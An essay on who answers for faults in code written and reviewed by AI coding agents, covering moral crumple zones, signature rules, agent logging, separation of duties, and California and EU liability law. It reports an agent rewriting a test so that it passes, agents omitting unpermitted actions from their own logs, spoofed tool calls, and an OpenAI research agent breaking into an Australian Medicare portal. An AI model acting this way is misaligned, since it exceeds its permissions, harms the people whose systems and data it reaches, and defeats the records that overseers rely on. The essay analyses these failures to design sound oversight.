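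### One faulty release

Suppose an agent writes the online shop's order cap and a second agent reviews it. The engineer who directs both agents approves the change and eight others on a Friday. When the queue is full, the new code discards orders that the shop has already accepted, which the specification forbids. By Monday it has discarded 1,200 orders, including a bakery's order for flour.

| | Before agents | With agents |
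|---|---|---|
| Who did the work? | The engineer | The writing agent |
| Who approved it? | A colleague | The engineer, relying on the reviewing agent |
| Who can explain it? | The engineer, and usually the colleague | Nobody from memory, but perhaps someone who reads the agents' logs |
| Who gets the blame? | The engineer and the colleague | The engineer, because hers is the only name on the change |
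| Who is legally liable? | Usually the shop | Usually the shop, perhaps with a claim against a supplier |

Before agents wrote most of a company's software, the people blamed for a fault had written or read the code, so they had a real chance to prevent it. An engineer who directs agents is now blamed for faults in code she didn't write and can't explain.

It is fair to hold a person accountable for harm if she had the knowledge, time and authority to prevent it. The engineer needed to know how the code treats a full queue, and she needed enough time to check it and permission to delay the release. If she lacked one of these, the shop should ask who could have given it to her. That may be the product manager who fixed the date, or the director who decided she could approve nine changes a day.

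The European Union's AI Act contains a similar condition for high-risk AI systems. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to exercise it, as Kainan and Hershman explain. The article doesn't list time, though time could count as support. Coding agents don't automatically fall under this rule.

People could escape accountability by deliberately staying ignorant, so the condition has to include what the engineer could reasonably have found out. If she had an hour to read the change and didn't, she has no excuse. The condition applies only to individuals. A company can fairly be made to pay for harm that none of its employees could have prevented, because it chose to use agents and keeps the profits.

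### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for the failure of an automated system she barely controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. The operators did make mistakes, but they were working from the wrong information.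 An engineer is in a similar position if she sees that all the tests pass but not that the agent rewrote one of them.

Elish also examines the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's. Similarly, if a software company calls its agents safe because a person approves every change, every fault that gets through counts as a failure of approval.

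Some automated systems fail without creating a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians who ran it couldn't have known, and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the cause. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the days after a well-publicised accident, and where they could see that something was wrong but couldn't correct it. The shop's on-call engineer is in this position, watching orders disappear all weekend without permission to restore the old version.

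Elish chose a few famous accidents, so her article shows that this can happen but not how often. It is also about public blame in the United States, not legal liability.

### A human signature on every change

A company that wants somebody to answer for its code can, most obviously, require a human to sign every change. Each change then has a named person responsible for it, who has a reason to review it carefully.

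Elish describes a similar plan from 2015, when Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The driver would keep all the responsibility for a lane change the car made. A driver can glance at the next lane before clicking, but an engineer has to read the code, and the ten reviewers in the earlier example had time to read only 32 of their team's 90 daily changes carefully. If all 90 need a signature, 58 changes a day will be signed without a careful reading, and the signatures won't show which ones.

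Each reviewer would also sign nine changes a day, or about 2,000 a year. If one change in 50 is faulty, she would review about 40 faulty changes a year, and she would have signed any that she missed.

The rule becomes fair if the company also stops releasing changes once its reviewers run out of time to review them. But this team would then release about a third of what its agents produce, and few companies would accept that for long.

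A more practical rule is to require a signature only for risky changes, and to have the reviewer record what she checked. The manager who let the other changes skip human review should answer for them. He has the authority to reverse that decision and can find out how often such changes fail. Companies may resist this rule because it moves some of the blame to managers.

### Records of an agent that is gone

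Once an agent's session has ended, the company has only the records it kept.

Kainan and Hershman propose logging every session, including the prompts, the agent's reasoning and replies, and every tool call. A signed record links these logs to the resulting commit. It must name the agent software, an accountable owner, the result, and when the work started and ended. Naming a human reviewer is optional. With these records, the shop could find when the agent decided to discard orders and the reason it wrote down, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what caused its behaviour.

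In one example of the format, an agent reviews code and the accountable owner is a team's email address. The company can send questions there, but the address doesn't identify anyone who had the time and authority to stop the change. A company that adopts the format should therefore require a person's name.

The signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record can still be false or incomplete. A missing record is also a warning sign, so Kainan and Hershman want it to stop the release. They point out that GitHub counts a required check as satisfied if it was skipped, so the check for records has to fail outright when a record is missing.

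It also matters who writes the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor wants to know whether an agent acted only with permission. The agent's log shows two permitted actions, but the agent may also have taken an action without permission and left it out. The log would be identical in either case, so the auditor can't use it to tell which happened. She can tell if the agent's messages pass through a gateway that keeps its own list of them. Approval records have the same weakness when the agent's own software writes them, because an entry shows only that something happened under a certain account.

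An independent review of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman cite this finding in arguing that the logs and the signing key should be kept where the agent can't reach them. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends separating four jobs: doing the work, recording it, auditing the record, and deciding what to do about the findings.

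Complete logs can contain customers' data and the company's secrets, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests showing each reader only the part they need. Developers would see the detailed steps and errors, and auditors would see the permissions and any overrides. The bakery would see only what happened to its own order, the stated reason, who is responsible and how to get a remedy.

### One person who directs both agents

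Many companies don't let the employee who enters an invoice also approve the payment. This principle is called separation of duties, and code review by a colleague applies it to software.

A second agent doesn't restore the separation if the same engineer directs both. She can decide what the reviewing agent gets to see, tell it to ignore a warning, or run it again until it approves. Suppose the reviewing agent wrongly approves a certain faulty change in 20% of its runs. If she may run it up to five times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval is

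1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

She may do this in good faith. Reviewing agents raise many objections that developers don't act on, so she may believe the first four refusals were mistakes.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends against marking an agent's work simply as "verified". The record should state who or what checked the work, on what evidence, how separate the checker was from the author, and what rule decided when checking stopped. If the rule allowed only one run per version, the engineer would have to change the code before trying again, and the record would show all her attempts.

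In a company with several engineers, a second person can own the reviewing agent. He sets its instructions and permissions, and only he can overrule it. He doesn't need to read every change, so one person could do this for a whole team. This keeps an engineer in a hurry from weakening or overruling the review, but it does little about faults that the writing and reviewing agents both miss.

A founder who runs a company alone can't separate duties. *When Agents Act Unwatched* advises recording the shared assumptions and the remaining risk where full independence is impossible. The founder could also pay an outsider to check the riskiest changes. Otherwise, customers should at least know that they are relying on one person's judgement.

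### California rules out one defence

The bakery may want compensation, whichever agent wrote the cap. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed four barriers to accountability for software: the large number of people involved, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in court that the AI did so autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) created this rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The wording is broad enough to include both the shop and the company that developed its coding agent.

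The law removes a defence but doesn't create a new right to compensation. The bakery would still have to show, for example, that the shop broke its contract or was careless. The shop could still present evidence about what caused the loss, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much someone else was at fault.

A company can't defend itself by saying "the agent did it", but it could argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable because no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do such a thing. The shop would have trouble arguing this because its own specification forbids losing accepted orders, which shows that it had thought of the danger. A vaguer specification might leave it in a better legal position, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

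### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals more directly with companies that own software without being liable for it. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless, so it makes no difference whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

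The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules cover only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. Member states have to pass their own laws to apply the directive.

The bakery would get nothing under these rules, which compensate individuals for injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The rules exclude data for professional use and property used only for professional purposes. The bakery would have to rely on its contract with the shop.

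A company that sells app-controlled heaters faces more legal risk. Suppose an agent writes an update that makes a heater overheat and burn a customer. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a product was probably sound when they sold it. This defence fails if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The company also can't defend itself by saying that nobody had read the code. The nearest defence is that the defect was impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, and member states can restrict that defence.

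Contracts can't limit what the company owes the injured customer. But providers of coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code, so the company may have to compensate the customer and recover nothing from the provider. It is unclear whether the provider would count as the manufacturer of a component, because the heater contains the agent's code but not the agent itself. Very small suppliers get some protection, because a manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from them. A large manufacturer may offer this to a solo founder who couldn't pay anyway.

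The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

This duty covers only evidence that the company has, so it seems to favour companies that never logged their agents' sessions. But those companies would have little evidence to defend themselves with if a court presumed that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. A court must presume this when it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

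An injured person generally has ten years from the date the product went on the market to start a claim, and up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for only six months, according to Kainan and Hershman. A company that deletes its coding agents' logs after six months could therefore face a claim nine years later with no record of how the code was written.

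### An agent in an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's handling of a 2026 break-in shows how accountability can fail even when everyone agrees which company is responsible. An internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which relies on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

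| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
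| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

Some reports date the break-in to 18 June, probably because it was still that day in the United States.

OpenAI found the incident while searching through billions of past agent runs. It told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. This is OpenAI's own account, though the agency confirmed the weakness.

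At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the company's response. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes another explanation, that staff were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

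Services Australia had the authority to close the portal but didn't know about the break-in. OpenAI knew by 12 August but took another 29 days to tell the agency. It sent the message to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for about a day and a half. The agent's records were good enough to reconstruct the break-in, but OpenAI seems to have lacked a person whose job was to tell the victim immediately, even with incomplete facts.

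OpenAI says it now does this. Kwon told the inquiry that the company monitors models in real time during training, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours. This is much faster than 83 days, though it is only one case.

OpenAI took the blame, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). No individual engineer became the moral crumple zone. As with the Therac-25, the public heard about the failure only after a long internal investigation, and no operator stood visibly next to the machine.

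Public blame didn't lead to legal consequences. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such break-ins. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary on a news aggregator, states that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

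In November the government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator able to impose significant penalties. It is also considering a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI, which could make a company criminally liable even if none of its staff intended harm.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from their own use of AI. Unlike an engineer, an executive usually has the authority to stop a project and to give reviewers more time. But the executive is further from the work, and will know about a fault only if somebody reports it.

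### When AI helps to decide who loses a job

The same questions arise when a company uses AI to manage people. Suppose the online shop has to cut 300 jobs. An AI system ranks the staff by merged pull requests and other records, and a human resources manager has four hours to confirm the 300 names, which gives her 48 seconds for each person.

She fails all three parts of the condition for fair accountability. She doesn't know that one engineer has few merged changes because he spent the spring helping new colleagues, and 48 seconds isn't long enough to find out. She may not have the authority to take him off the list, because the total is fixed and she would have to add someone else. The executives who set the total, chose the measure and allowed one afternoon had much more control over the result, so they should answer for it.

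An employee who loses a job this way will find the decision harder to challenge than a faulty order cap, because a wrong ranking can be hard to recognise, while a lost order is plainly a mistake. To explain a ranking, the company needs a record of the data the system used, the weight it gave each measure, and any names a person added or removed. If the manager never changed the list, the record would suggest that her approval was a formality.

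The wording of California's section 1714.46 covers more than faulty software. If an employee sued over harm that the ranking allegedly caused, the shop couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. But the section doesn't make a dismissal unlawful, so the employee would still need a legal ground for the suit, such as discrimination.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that help decide on promotions and dismissals as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, employers that use them will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer would struggle to show that a manager with 48 seconds per person and no power to shorten the list meets that requirement.
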